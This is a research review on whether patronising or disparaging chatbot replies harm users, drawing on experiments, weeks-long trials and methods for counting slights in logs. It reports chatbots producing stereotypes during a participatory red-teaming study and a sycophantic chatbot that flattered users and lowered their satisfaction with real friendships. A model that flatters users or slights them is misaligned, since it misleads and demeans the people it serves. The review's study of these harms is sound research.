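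The most useful experiment is about advice. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine themselves in two situations, such as planning a fast-food dinner despite having high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot about the plan, and GPT-4o generated a reply in one of three styles. Blunt replies told the person what not to do and what to do instead. Polite replies made a gentle suggestion. The third kind included a disapproving remark, as if by accident, and then a correction. One such reply called a meal "less nutritious", apologised and proposed a vegetable wrap.

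Participants rated from 1 to 7 how angry the reply made them. The averages were 2.45 for the blunt chatbot, 2.39 for the one with the slips and 1.73 for the polite one. Compared with the polite chatbot, the blunt one raised anger by 0.70 standard deviations and the one with the slips by 0.64. The differences are sizeable, but participants in every group still disagreed, on average, that the reply had made them angry.

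The slips are the closest match to a microaggression, because they reveal a demeaning opinion despite a friendly manner. They caused about as much anger as blunt orders, so softening a disapproving remark doesn't necessarily make it harmless. They also caused slightly more guilt than politeness did (2.53 against 2.10). But participants found the slips more surprising and more engaging, and what irritated some people may have amused others.

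Cox and colleagues counted each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference in anger is large enough to hold up in a stricter analysis, but the difference in guilt might not be. A more basic limit is that nobody was criticised for their own dinner. Real criticism might hurt more, especially if it touches on disability or race.

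Users can notice condescension from a chatbot. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour after moderators had removed their comments. Participants found the first set of chatbots condescending and the conversations turned defensive, so the researchers gave the next set a more casual tone. However, these users had just been reprimanded and might have resented any chatbot that asked why they had posted the comment.

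Two studies of rude robots had different results. Roth and colleagues found that people played a strategy game worse when a humanoid robot disparaged them than when it praised them. Rea and colleagues, cited by Cox and colleagues, found that an impolite exercise robot made people feel more competitive and work harder. Both studies are about performance, and a person can train harder while feeling worse. The first study also compared insults with praise, so the praise may have improved people's play as much as the insults worsened it.

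### Chatbots that repeat a stereotype

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model insults a group the user belongs to. The 20 participants were students or graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce stereotypes about their group, which is a way to test a model's safeguards.

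Distress and negative emotion rose sharply, and so did participants' expectation that others would look down on them. Collective self-esteem fell, though the drop was only just significant (p = 0.049). Individual self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or feeling that their future might not turn out well.

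Kim and colleagues used some of the same measures as Wenzel's team, but their results only partly matched. Collective self-esteem fell in both studies. Individual self-esteem and positive mood fell among Wenzel's Black participants but not significantly among Kim's, and the rise in negative emotion that Kim's team found is absent from Wenzel's summary. The studies differ in too many ways for these results to contradict each other, but neither counts as a replication of the other.

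Kim's study also had no comparison group, so the chatbots' words may not have caused all of the distress. The task was hard and frustrating, and participants who found it more frustrating had larger increases in negative emotion (a correlation of 0.54). Participants also drew on their own experiences of discrimination to write their messages, which could be upsetting whatever the chatbot replied. One participant felt ashamed of trying to make a chatbot call them inferior, even though the researchers judged that all of their attempts had failed. A comparison group that spent 45 minutes eliciting stereotypes about other people would have helped separate these causes.

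Many of the replies were openly contemptuous, and participants had asked for them. An unprompted slight to a user planning a holiday is much milder, but the user hasn't prepared for it and can't take pride in having exposed a flaw, as some of Kim's participants did.

### Does it matter that no person is behind it?

A slight from a machine might hurt less than one from a person, mainly because a machine has no contempt for anyone. The main reason to doubt this is that people often react to machines as if they were people. Nass and colleagues called this idea "computers are social actors" in 1994. It holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even though they know computers aren't conscious. For example, users are polite to voice assistants and judge a synthetic voice's personality much as they would a person's.

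Experiments on exclusion come closer to showing that a machine can hurt people than politeness towards machines does. Many use Cyberball, an online game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Zadro, Williams and Richardson used it in 2004 to compare exclusion by people with exclusion by a computer. Their paper, cited in *Perspectives from Naive Participants and Experienced Social Science Researchers on Addressing Embodiment* (2023), concluded that exclusion by a computer is enough to lower people's reported belonging, control, self-esteem and sense of meaningful existence. The effect was similar whether participants thought they were playing with people or with a computer. It persisted even when participants were told that the other players were following a script, so nobody could have meant to exclude them.

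This is the best direct evidence that a slight can hurt without a person behind it. But people who have just been left out of a game will report feeling left out, so some of the measured effect may simply be an accurate description of what happened. *Beyond Attention* (2025) gives this suspicion some support. People felt excluded when a robot excluded them, and this feeling accounted for the effect on needs such as belonging, but not for the change in their mood.

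*Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023) cites studies in which people felt excluded when robots spoke to each other in a "robot language", or when a robot said it didn't want to interact with them again. A patronising chatbot instead gives the user unwelcome attention, so we can only guess whether a result about being ignored applies to being pitied.

Intention matters more when people judge how wrong something is. Bigman and colleagues found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates against women in hiring than when a person does, largely because they attribute less prejudice to an algorithm. In *Is It Because I'm Black?*, Hayes, Carter and Sbrocco showed African American viewers a video of an experimenter committing a microaggression against a Black participant. Viewers found it more offensive from a white or Hispanic experimenter than from a Black one. If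 the same words offend less from someone unlikely to despise the target, they might offend even less from software.

These findings can be reconciled with the ones on exclusion. Viewers and survey respondents were judging what somebody else went through, and outrage depends on motive. Being left out may hurt before a person thinks about motive at all. A user could be hurt by a chatbot's pity and then decide that there is nobody to be angry with. That decision might shorten the hurt, which would matter a great deal for whether slights add up over time, but none of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out.

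Familiarity with chatbots may also weaken people's social reactions to them. *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014), which included a study of exclusion by a conversational program, cautioned that people might react differently if they knew the program was artificial or doubted that it could choose to exclude them. People now use chatbots every day and know what they are. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) cites a newer Cyberball study whose title reports that the tendency to treat AI players as social beings "diminishes among the young". In that study an AI player was left out, so it measured people's sympathy for a machine rather than their distress at being excluded themselves.

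People also differ in how human they find an assistant. Wenzel and Kaufman cite an analysis of Amazon Echo reviews in which more than half the reviewers referred to the device as an object. They also cite a longitudinal study by Cho and colleagues, in which many users began by treating their assistant as a person and stopped when it fell short of their expectations. If patronising replies have the same effect, users may habituate to them, as each one makes the chatbot seem less like a person and the next one easier to ignore. Lonely people are more inclined to see an assistant as human, so they might habituate more slowly.

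It isn't clear whether a more human-like machine provokes a stronger reaction. Cox and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting results. Ghazali and colleagues found that commands about diet annoyed people more when they came as plain text than from a robot with social cues. Roubroeks and colleagues found that people resisted advice about saving energy or other resources more when it came from a more human-like source.

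### No audience, and an easy exit

Most conversations with chatbots are private. A waiter who speaks to a blind customer's companion humiliates the customer in front of other people, while a chatbot user can close a condescending answer without anyone else seeing it. This ought to make the chatbot's slight milder, but none of these experiments varied whether anyone else was present. Wenzel's participants had a researcher on the call, and Kim's were on a recorded video call, so both studies may overstate how much a slight hurts people who are alone with a chatbot.

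It should also be easier to abandon a chatbot than a relative, a carer or a boss. Some users cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions over its tone, but most of Mengesha's participants changed their own speech and kept using the technology. Wenzel's team recruited only people who used voice technology at least several times a week, which excluded anyone who had given up on it after too many failures. The people most hurt by machines may therefore be missing from studies of regular users, which would make the average effect look smaller than it is.

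Giving up the technology is hardest for people who depend on it, such as someone who can't type and may need voice control to send a message. Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that recognition errors could harm disabled Black users in particular, because they may lose access to a tool they need as well as feel slighted. This concern is reasonable, but the experiment didn't compare people who relied on an assistant with people who could do without it.

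### Trust in the machine, and memories of other slights

A slight from a machine may hurt more than one from a person if the user trusts the machine's judgement, because it can seem to reflect what everyone thinks rather than one person's view. One of Kim's participants felt as if "the whole world" were talking through the chatbot, since it had learned from what people in general write. Several others concluded that people probably held such views in private but were too polite to voice them.

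This is the most distinctive way a chatbot might do harm, but the only direct evidence for it is what a few participants said in interviews. Cox and colleagues report some indirect support from Metzger and colleagues, who found that people trust authoritative-sounding chatbots more. The same trust can also help. Some of Kim's participants were comforted when a chatbot refused to disparage them, and took the refusal as a sign that its training data contained kinder opinions too.

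A patronising reply could harm users who trust the chatbot, even if it doesn't upset them. For example, if a reply casts doubt on whether a disabled user can manage a trip alone, the user may start to doubt it too. Researchers might detect this by asking about users' confidence or plans, but would miss it if they asked only about mood.

The best evidence that a machine's slight can hurt some groups more than others involves slights that resemble ones they have met before. In Wenzel's experiment, identical failures affected Black participants more than white ones. In Kim's, some participants painfully re-examined past experiences when a chatbot's words closely matched discrimination they had faced. A disabled person who has often heard "How inspiring!" from strangers may react more strongly to it from a chatbot than someone who has never heard it.

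If so, most of the hurt from a chatbot's reply may depend on what people have already said to the user, and chatbots would do the most harm to users whom other people slight most often. The harm that chatbots add would also be hard to measure, because the same users would be receiving slights from both people and chatbots. Neither experiment separated the memory of past slights from the expectation of new ones. A clumsy reply might hurt someone who has read about biased AI but hasn't experienced much discrimination.

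## What have studies that followed chatbot users for weeks or months found?

Trials lasting a few weeks have mostly found that chatbots make little or no difference to people's average loneliness or emotional health. None seems to have tested whether users who received more patronising replies fared worse. Two came close by randomly giving some people a cold chatbot or one that kept challenging them. After three or four weeks, their emotional wellbeing was about the same as that of people given a warm or flattering chatbot.

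### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked). Personal topics included, for example, what the participant felt most grateful for, and non-personal topics included how historical events had shaped modern technology.

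After four weeks, the researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life). In the October 2025 revision, they found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, published in March 2025, was less clear-cut. It reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and that personal topics made people slightly lonelier. The differences in loneliness were tiny, roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation or less. They also depended on adjusting for how long each person spent with ChatGPT, which can distort the comparison because the voices themselves led people to talk for longer. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes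 a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed.

Suppose two participants each spend six minutes a day with ChatGPT, one talking and the other typing. Six minutes is ordinary for someone who talks but unusually long for someone who types, and the participant who types may be doing it so much because she is lonely. The adjustment for time spent compares people like these two, so it can make typing look harmful even if typing has no effect. This may be why the findings didn't survive the revision.

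In both versions, people who used ChatGPT more were worse off at the end. A heading in the March version said that daily use "impacts" loneliness, but the experiment can't show that, because participants decided how long to continue after the first five minutes. If a man's closest friend moves away in the second week, he may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start wouldn't account for this, because his loneliness began later. The revised abstract is worded more carefully and refers to people who "voluntarily" used the chatbot more.

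### Chatbots compared with word games, strangers and journals

Everyone in that experiment had a chatbot, so it couldn't compare having one with not having one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure that includes a sense of belonging to one's community.

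The one difference was that after one and two weeks, people with Replika were more likely to say they wanted company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, which could be healthy. It could also mean the chatbot left people feeling in need of company.

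Guingrich and Graziano measured self-esteem, the outcome most relevant to slights, in all four of their surveys, but they did not publish a comparison of it between the groups. Self-esteem at the start of the study was one of five measures they used to identify the more vulnerable Replika users, who reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other users did. Lower self-esteem at the start also helped to predict who would see Replika as more humanlike. This result is weak because it comes from a statistical model with 20 predictors for only 78 people, and a more cautious model of the same data did not include self-esteem. Their data are public, so another researcher could compare the groups.

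*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester students. Each day for two weeks, the students either texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

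*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which CESifo, an economic research network based in Munich, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. This doesn't necessarily contradict the smaller trials, because a trial of 183 people can easily be too small to show an effect that is obvious among 12,000.

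### A year on Character.AI

Most experiments end after a few weeks, so research on slower changes has to rely on surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. Intensive users at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start. These users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for part of the link between intensive use and lower wellbeing.

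The claim in the paper's subtitle that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing is a stretch. Use at the first survey had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later. The link was indirect, through use at the second survey, when the researchers also measured wellbeing and time spent with other people. A woman who loses her job may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and her answers would fit the researchers' explanation even if the chatbot hadn't affected her wellbeing.

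Average agreement with "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" also fell, from 4.50 in the first survey to 3.82 in the second. Zhang and colleagues did not survey anyone who didn't use chatbots, so there is no way to tell whether chatbots contributed to the drop.

Only 37.1% of the original participants took part in the second survey. Nearly all the others had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, which means that few can have dropped out because of the study itself. But the heaviest users and the people with the highest wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for such differences as well as they could, but no correction can show what happened to the people who were missing. If some users gave up on chatbots because the characters belittled them, the researchers could not have known, because they did not ask how the characters treated people.

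404 Media mentions another long study, by the laboratory behind the experiment with students. It surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that people who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. Because it has more than two surveys, it can better show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first, but it also measures how much people use chatbots, not what the chatbots say to them.

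### What people's own accounts can show

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks, then asked users directly whether a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers asked 89 of the participants to talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress or their relationships. The other 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbots than the second did, but not more dependent on AI.

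One of the two final survey questions relevant to slights was whether participants had developed "negative self-perception and loss of autonomy" because of AI. On average, both groups strongly disagreed (1.16 out of 5 for active users and 1.25 for the others). This is mildly reassuring, but the question combines two harms, and someone who had suffered only one might not have known how to answer.

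The other question was whether AI had made participants' mental health problems worse. Active users disagreed less strongly than the others (1.57, against 1.22), and the difference was statistically significant. But 57% of active users had reported a mental health condition before the study, compared with 48% of the others, and people without such problems would be unlikely to say that AI had made them worse. The weekly surveys did not include a measure of mental health that could have resolved this.

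In an earlier survey, Chandra and other researchers asked 283 people with experience of mental health problems about the psychological risks of chatbots. Their classification separates harm that people feel immediately from harm that develops slowly. This distinction matters for slights, and people's memories are a much better guide to immediate harm than to slow harm.

A user may well remember a reply that made her cry and why it hurt. Such accounts can reveal kinds of harm that researchers would not have thought to ask about. But if her confidence declines slightly each month, there may be no single moment to remember, and she can't know how confident she would have been without the chatbot. She may overlook harm it caused, or blame it for a decline that would have happened anyway. The survey also can't show how common either kind of harm is, because people with a story to tell may be more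 likely to answer.

In the Replika experiment, the more humanlike participants found Replika, the more they thought it had helped their relationships and social life (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). But seeing it as humanlike had no significant link to their scores for social health. People may misjudge a chatbot's harms in the same way.

### Trials that changed the chatbot's manner

The most relevant trials randomly assigned people to chatbots with different manners and had them return repeatedly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often ones in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One group's chatbot was sycophantic and affirmed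 their views, another's was neutral and took no side, and a third's challenged them by pointing out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. A fourth group had no chatbot.

People felt better just after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral or challenging one. But over the three weeks, its effect on emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of the other two. A chatbot that found fault with people's reasoning 12 times apparently did them no more emotional harm than one that agreed with them.

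This is only indirect evidence about slights, because Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three versions the same instructions about tone. A chatbot that says "You haven't considered how your sister will take this" challenges a plan, while one that says "Family matters are complicated, so perhaps let someone else handle this" slights the person who made it. Challenging users can even be a sign of respect, since it treats them as able to cope with an argument.

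The trial also found an effect that a questionnaire about mood would have missed. Within three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social life than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with others. The sycophantic chatbot had made them feel almost as well understood as the people around them did, so those people may have seemed less special. A patronising chatbot might have the opposite effect by making users' friends seem considerate in comparison, but nobody has tested this.

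*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of warmth instead of agreement. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

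After a month, people who used warmer versions of the chatbot had the same emotional health, on average, as people who used colder ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so coldness is unlikely to have had more than a very small average effect. The trial could detect small effects, since people assigned to discuss emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to debate government policy.

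Participants also got used to the cold versions. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell and those of the cold versions rose. This looks more like habituation than sensitisation, although people can find a chatbot more engaging without being less hurt by it.

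Although coldness had no average effect on emotional health, one result suggests that it could still upset some people. At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions. Only some participants chose to say goodbye, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a cold reply to a friendly goodbye is probably as close as any of these trials came to a slight.

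However, a cold chatbot isn't necessarily condescending. A formal answer to a question about mortgages doesn't imply that the user can't understand them, and a very warm chatbot may be more likely to pity people. If warm versions patronised users more and cold versions made them feel less welcome, the two harms could have cancelled out. Kirk and colleagues did not report how often any version was patronising.

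*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compares versions of a chatbot with and without empathy that coached people to exercise over several weeks. It reports that the empathetic version inspired more trust and seemed better at getting people to walk more, but the version without empathy also received good ratings. A coach without sympathy is merely businesslike, which is a smaller change in manner than coldness, so this trial provides even less evidence about slights than the one with cold chatbots.

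### Why average effects can hide the harm

These studies show that following chatbot users for weeks is practical. The table lists how many people stayed to the end, and how close each study came to examining disparaging or patronising replies. One listed study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested whether it matters if a chatbot giving relationship advice knows personal facts about the user.

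| Study | Length | People who finished | Disparaging or patronising replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 | Not varied; the researchers classified emotional cues in the messages |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 155 of 183 | Not varied, and no measure reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | 439 of 1,182 | Neither varied nor measured |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | 149, after about a quarter dropped out | Not varied; one final question about self-perception |
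| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 992 | Not varied, and no measure reported |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84% of those with a chatbot | Not varied; one version challenged users' views in the same tone |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,820 of 1,996 | Varied coldness, not disparagement |

People will also use a chatbot more than a study requires. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, in which participants had to use the app twice a week but used it 3.5 days a week on average. So a long study of chatbot slights is feasible, provided the slights don't drive people away.

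But the average effect of using a chatbot combines any harm from its slights with the effects of everything else it does. Suppose a chatbot's useful advice raises users' wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations and its condescension lowers it by the same amount. A trial comparing it with word games would find no effect, and a company might conclude that the chatbot was harmless when it could have improved users' wellbeing by not being condescending. Comparing two equally condescending chatbots doesn't solve the problem, because the harm is the same in both groups and cancels out.

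Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If a chatbot lowers the emotional health of one user in 20 by half a standard deviation and leaves the rest unaffected, the average falls by only 0.025 standard deviations. Even the trial of cold and warm chatbots, with about 2,000 participants, was too small to detect that change. A trial would have a better chance if it recruited the people most likely to be slighted. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Chandra and colleagues deliberately recruited people with mental health conditions, and none focused on people with physical or sensory disabilities.

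Participants may also have received very few slights. The 300,000 messages in the ChatGPT experiment average about 306 per person. If half were ChatGPT's replies and one reply in 100 was a slight, the average participant received one or two slights in four weeks, far too few to test whether the harm from slights accumulates. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an older model than the one whose tone users complained about in 2026.

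Researchers may remove the behaviour in question before a trial begins. When Akbulut and colleagues ran a pilot with 119 people, they noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they told it not to. A chatbot in a trial may therefore treat people better than the same model does elsewhere. Their main finding was that people's views of how competent, useful and close to them the chatbot seemed changed over five days mainly because they kept using it, not because of what it knew about them. Without a comparison group, a researcher who gave everyone a patronising chatbot could easily blame its manner for changes in opinion that came from repeated use.

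None of these studies reports how much of the distress from one conversation remained the next day, which determines whether small slights build up. Kirk and colleagues may already have the data to estimate something similar, because they recorded people's moods just before and after each emotional conversation. They could check whether someone who left Monday's conversation in a worse mood than usual was still in a worse mood when Tuesday's began.

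## How can slights and their effects be measured in real conversations?

Conversations with chatbots leave a written record, so researchers can count the slights a user received instead of relying on the user's memory. Counting them is still difficult because disabled people often disagree about whether a remark is a slight, and software that searches for rare slights will mostly flag harmless replies. Mood and self-esteem are easier to measure because psychologists already have short questionnaires that people can answer every day. But nobody seems to have published a validated questionnaire about slights from chatbots.

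### Three counts that can disagree

Coders can use a written definition to count the slights in a chatbot's replies. Members of the group concerned can read the same replies and say which ones they find demeaning. Users can also report which slights they noticed and how they felt.

Suppose a chatbot tells Omar, who is deaf, that it's "amazing" he travels alone. The coders record a slight and seven out of ten deaf readers agree, but Omar is pleased. Later the chatbot repeats an explanation at his request, and he finds its tone contemptuous, although neither the coders nor the readers see anything wrong with it. The log and Omar's own report each show one slight that day, but for different messages.

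| Count | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Logged slights | Would users be better off if the chatbot wrote differently? |
| Judged slights | Does the coders' definition match what the group itself finds demeaning? |
| Noticed slights | Do slights hurt because users notice them, or in some other way? |

Logged slights are the closest measure of what users were exposed to, and they are the ones a company could change. Noticed slights help explain how any harm occurs. If users with more logged slights lose confidence without noticing any condescension, they may have accepted the low view of them that the chatbot's replies implied.

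Counting slights from the log also helps to answer Lilienfeld's objection that anxious or irritable people report more slights. The count doesn't depend on what users noticed or remembered, so if users with more logged slights are more distressed, a tendency to notice or remember slights can't be the reason.

Distress can also affect what the chatbot writes, because upset users may prompt more patronising replies. Comparing replies to similar messages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

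Coders also have to read the user's message, since "Take a breath" is patronising only if the user isn't panicking. But the message may reveal the user's mood, and a coder who knows that someone is miserable may find more slights. Coders should therefore not see users' questionnaire answers, and they could read short exchanges from many users in random order instead of one person's whole history.

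### Who decides what counts

People in the affected group don't always agree on what counts as a slight. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had disabled people look for subtle ableism in short stories by GPT-4o. In one story, a blind woman called Emily smells her freshly brewed coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of participants called the line ableist, objecting to the excessive praise and low expectations. If researchers counted only the lines that a majority called ableist, they would leave this one out despite those objections.

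Personal experience affects these judgements too. In *Are Compliments Bad Now?*, Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues (2026) asked 135 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely short workplace dialogues were to contain a gender microaggression. For a dialogue about gender roles, men gave an average of 2.32, women 3.07 and non-binary people 3.68. On four of the eight dialogues adapted from real microaggressions, people who had experienced such remarks at work gave significantly higher ratings than those who had not.

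A study can record the share of readers who object to each reply, rather than a simple yes or no. Researchers could then test whether replies that 90% of readers object to do more harm to users than replies that 30% object to. The readers should have the same kind of disability as the user where possible, since a blind reader may not know what an autistic user finds infantilising.

Participants should also answer for themselves rather than use AI. Lagos Rojas and colleagues excluded six of their original 141 participants for using AI to answer, including one whose answer contained the words "Ask ChatGPT".

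### How well models recognise slights

Few research teams could pay people to read hundreds of thousands of replies, so software has to do some of the reading. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) tested how well AI models do this by comparing their ratings of 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist, with ratings from 130 disabled people.

The disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07 out of 10, while three commercial toxicity filters averaged between 3.34 and 4.03. (The paper's text puts the filters' average at 2.46, which doesn't match its table, but the gap is large either way.) Language models came closer to the disabled raters, with averages from 5.32 for Gemini to 6.91 for Llama. Some of the models' biggest errors were on comments that sound kind. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism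 makes you smart" a 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

This is discouraging because chatbots' slights usually sound kind. But toxicity may have been the wrong thing to ask about. When Phutane and colleagues asked the models to rate how ableist the comments were, the average ratings from GPT-4 (7.73) and Llama (7.34) were close to the disabled raters' average of 7.15. Gemini rated the comments too low on average, and Claude rated them too high. Claude and Llama also overrated the harmless comments, one of which explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. A detector with this fault might flag a chatbot for explaining ableism to someone who asked about it.

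Those models date from 2024. Lagos Rojas and colleagues gave their workplace dialogues to seven models available in August 2025, including GPT-5, and found the opposite problem. On the eight dialogues with microaggressions, the models' average ratings ranged from 4.66 to 5.00, compared with 3.04 to 4.73 for people. Only one of the models' 560 explanations expressed any doubt, while about 8% of the human ones did.

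The instructions may explain much of the difference. Lagos Rojas and colleagues gave the models a definition of a gender microaggression and asked whether each dialogue contained one, while Phutane and colleagues gave their models no definitions. A researcher could therefore get a high or a low count from the same log by rewording the question. Models and people both recognised the two harmless dialogues in the workplace study as harmless, but two easy cases don't show how often a model would flag an ordinary reply.

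*Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) describes a detector trained specifically to find condescension, using extracts from news articles. It was tested on 1,046 extracts, of which 105 were patronising. The paper's figures imply that it flagged 92 extracts, 52 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 52/92, or 0.565. Its recall, the share of patronising extracts it found, was 52/105, or 0.495.

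The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 score was 0.528 out of a possible 1. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Another version of the detector flagged nearly everything, so it found every patronising extract but had an F1 of 0.187.

Xiang and colleagues used BERT, a language model much smaller and older than those in today's chatbots. They tested it on journalism about vulnerable groups, not on replies to one person. Current models may do far better, but a researcher would have to measure their accuracy on chatbot replies before relying on them.

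### Why most flags would be false

When slights are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are slights, and a detector catches 80% of slights (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless replies (its specificity). It would flag 80 slights and 495 harmless replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slights | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
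| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, or about 14%. A researcher who counted every flag as a slight would estimate the rate of slights at 5.75%, almost six times the true figure. Xiang and colleagues' detector has a specificity of about 96%. More than half of its flags were correct, but only because a tenth of the extracts were patronising. If 1% had been patronising, about 11% of its flags would have been correct.

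Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied users' hostility towards chatbots in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* They searched about 1.5 million messages with a list of hostile phrases and with the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation filter. The two methods agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

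They then checked a sample of the messages that the phrase list had flagged, mostly using a language model, and found that only 37.6% of the flags were correct. For hatred of an identity group, only one flag in 76 was correct. Many false flags came from fiction, quotations or computer code. A search for patronising phrases would produce similar false flags, for example when a chatbot plays a snobbish butler at the user's request or quotes a rude email that the user wants to answer.

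Removing the false flags lowered the estimated share of messages that mistreated the chatbot from 3.00% to 0.90%. But this correction did not account for cases that both methods had missed. The researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four such cases. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and they used a broader definition of mistreatment for it. Still, if even one in 20 unflagged messages was a missed case, the missed cases would far outnumber those counted in the 0.90%.

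### Correcting the count

People can correct the estimate by reading random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies. In the example with 10,000 replies, suppose they read 300 of the 575 flagged replies and find 42 slights (14%). They also read 1,000 of the 9,425 unflagged replies and find two (0.2%). The estimated total is 0.14 × 575 + 0.002 × 9,425, or about 99 slights, which is close to the true number. The uncertainty range is roughly 0.7% to 1.5% of all replies. It is this wide largely because the estimate of missed slights is based on only two cases.

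Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that uses the detector's error rates instead. Let θ be the true rate of slights, p the share of replies flagged, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Flags come from slights that the detector catches and from harmless replies that it gets wrong:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives:

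θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.0075/0.75, which is 1%.

When slights are rare, the formula is reliable only if the error rates are very accurate. If researchers estimated the specificity from 1,000 harmless replies and the sensitivity from 200 slights, the 95% confidence interval for the share of replies that are slights would run from zero to nearly 3%. If they assumed a specificity of 95% when it was really 94%, they would estimate that share at 2.3% when it was really 1%.

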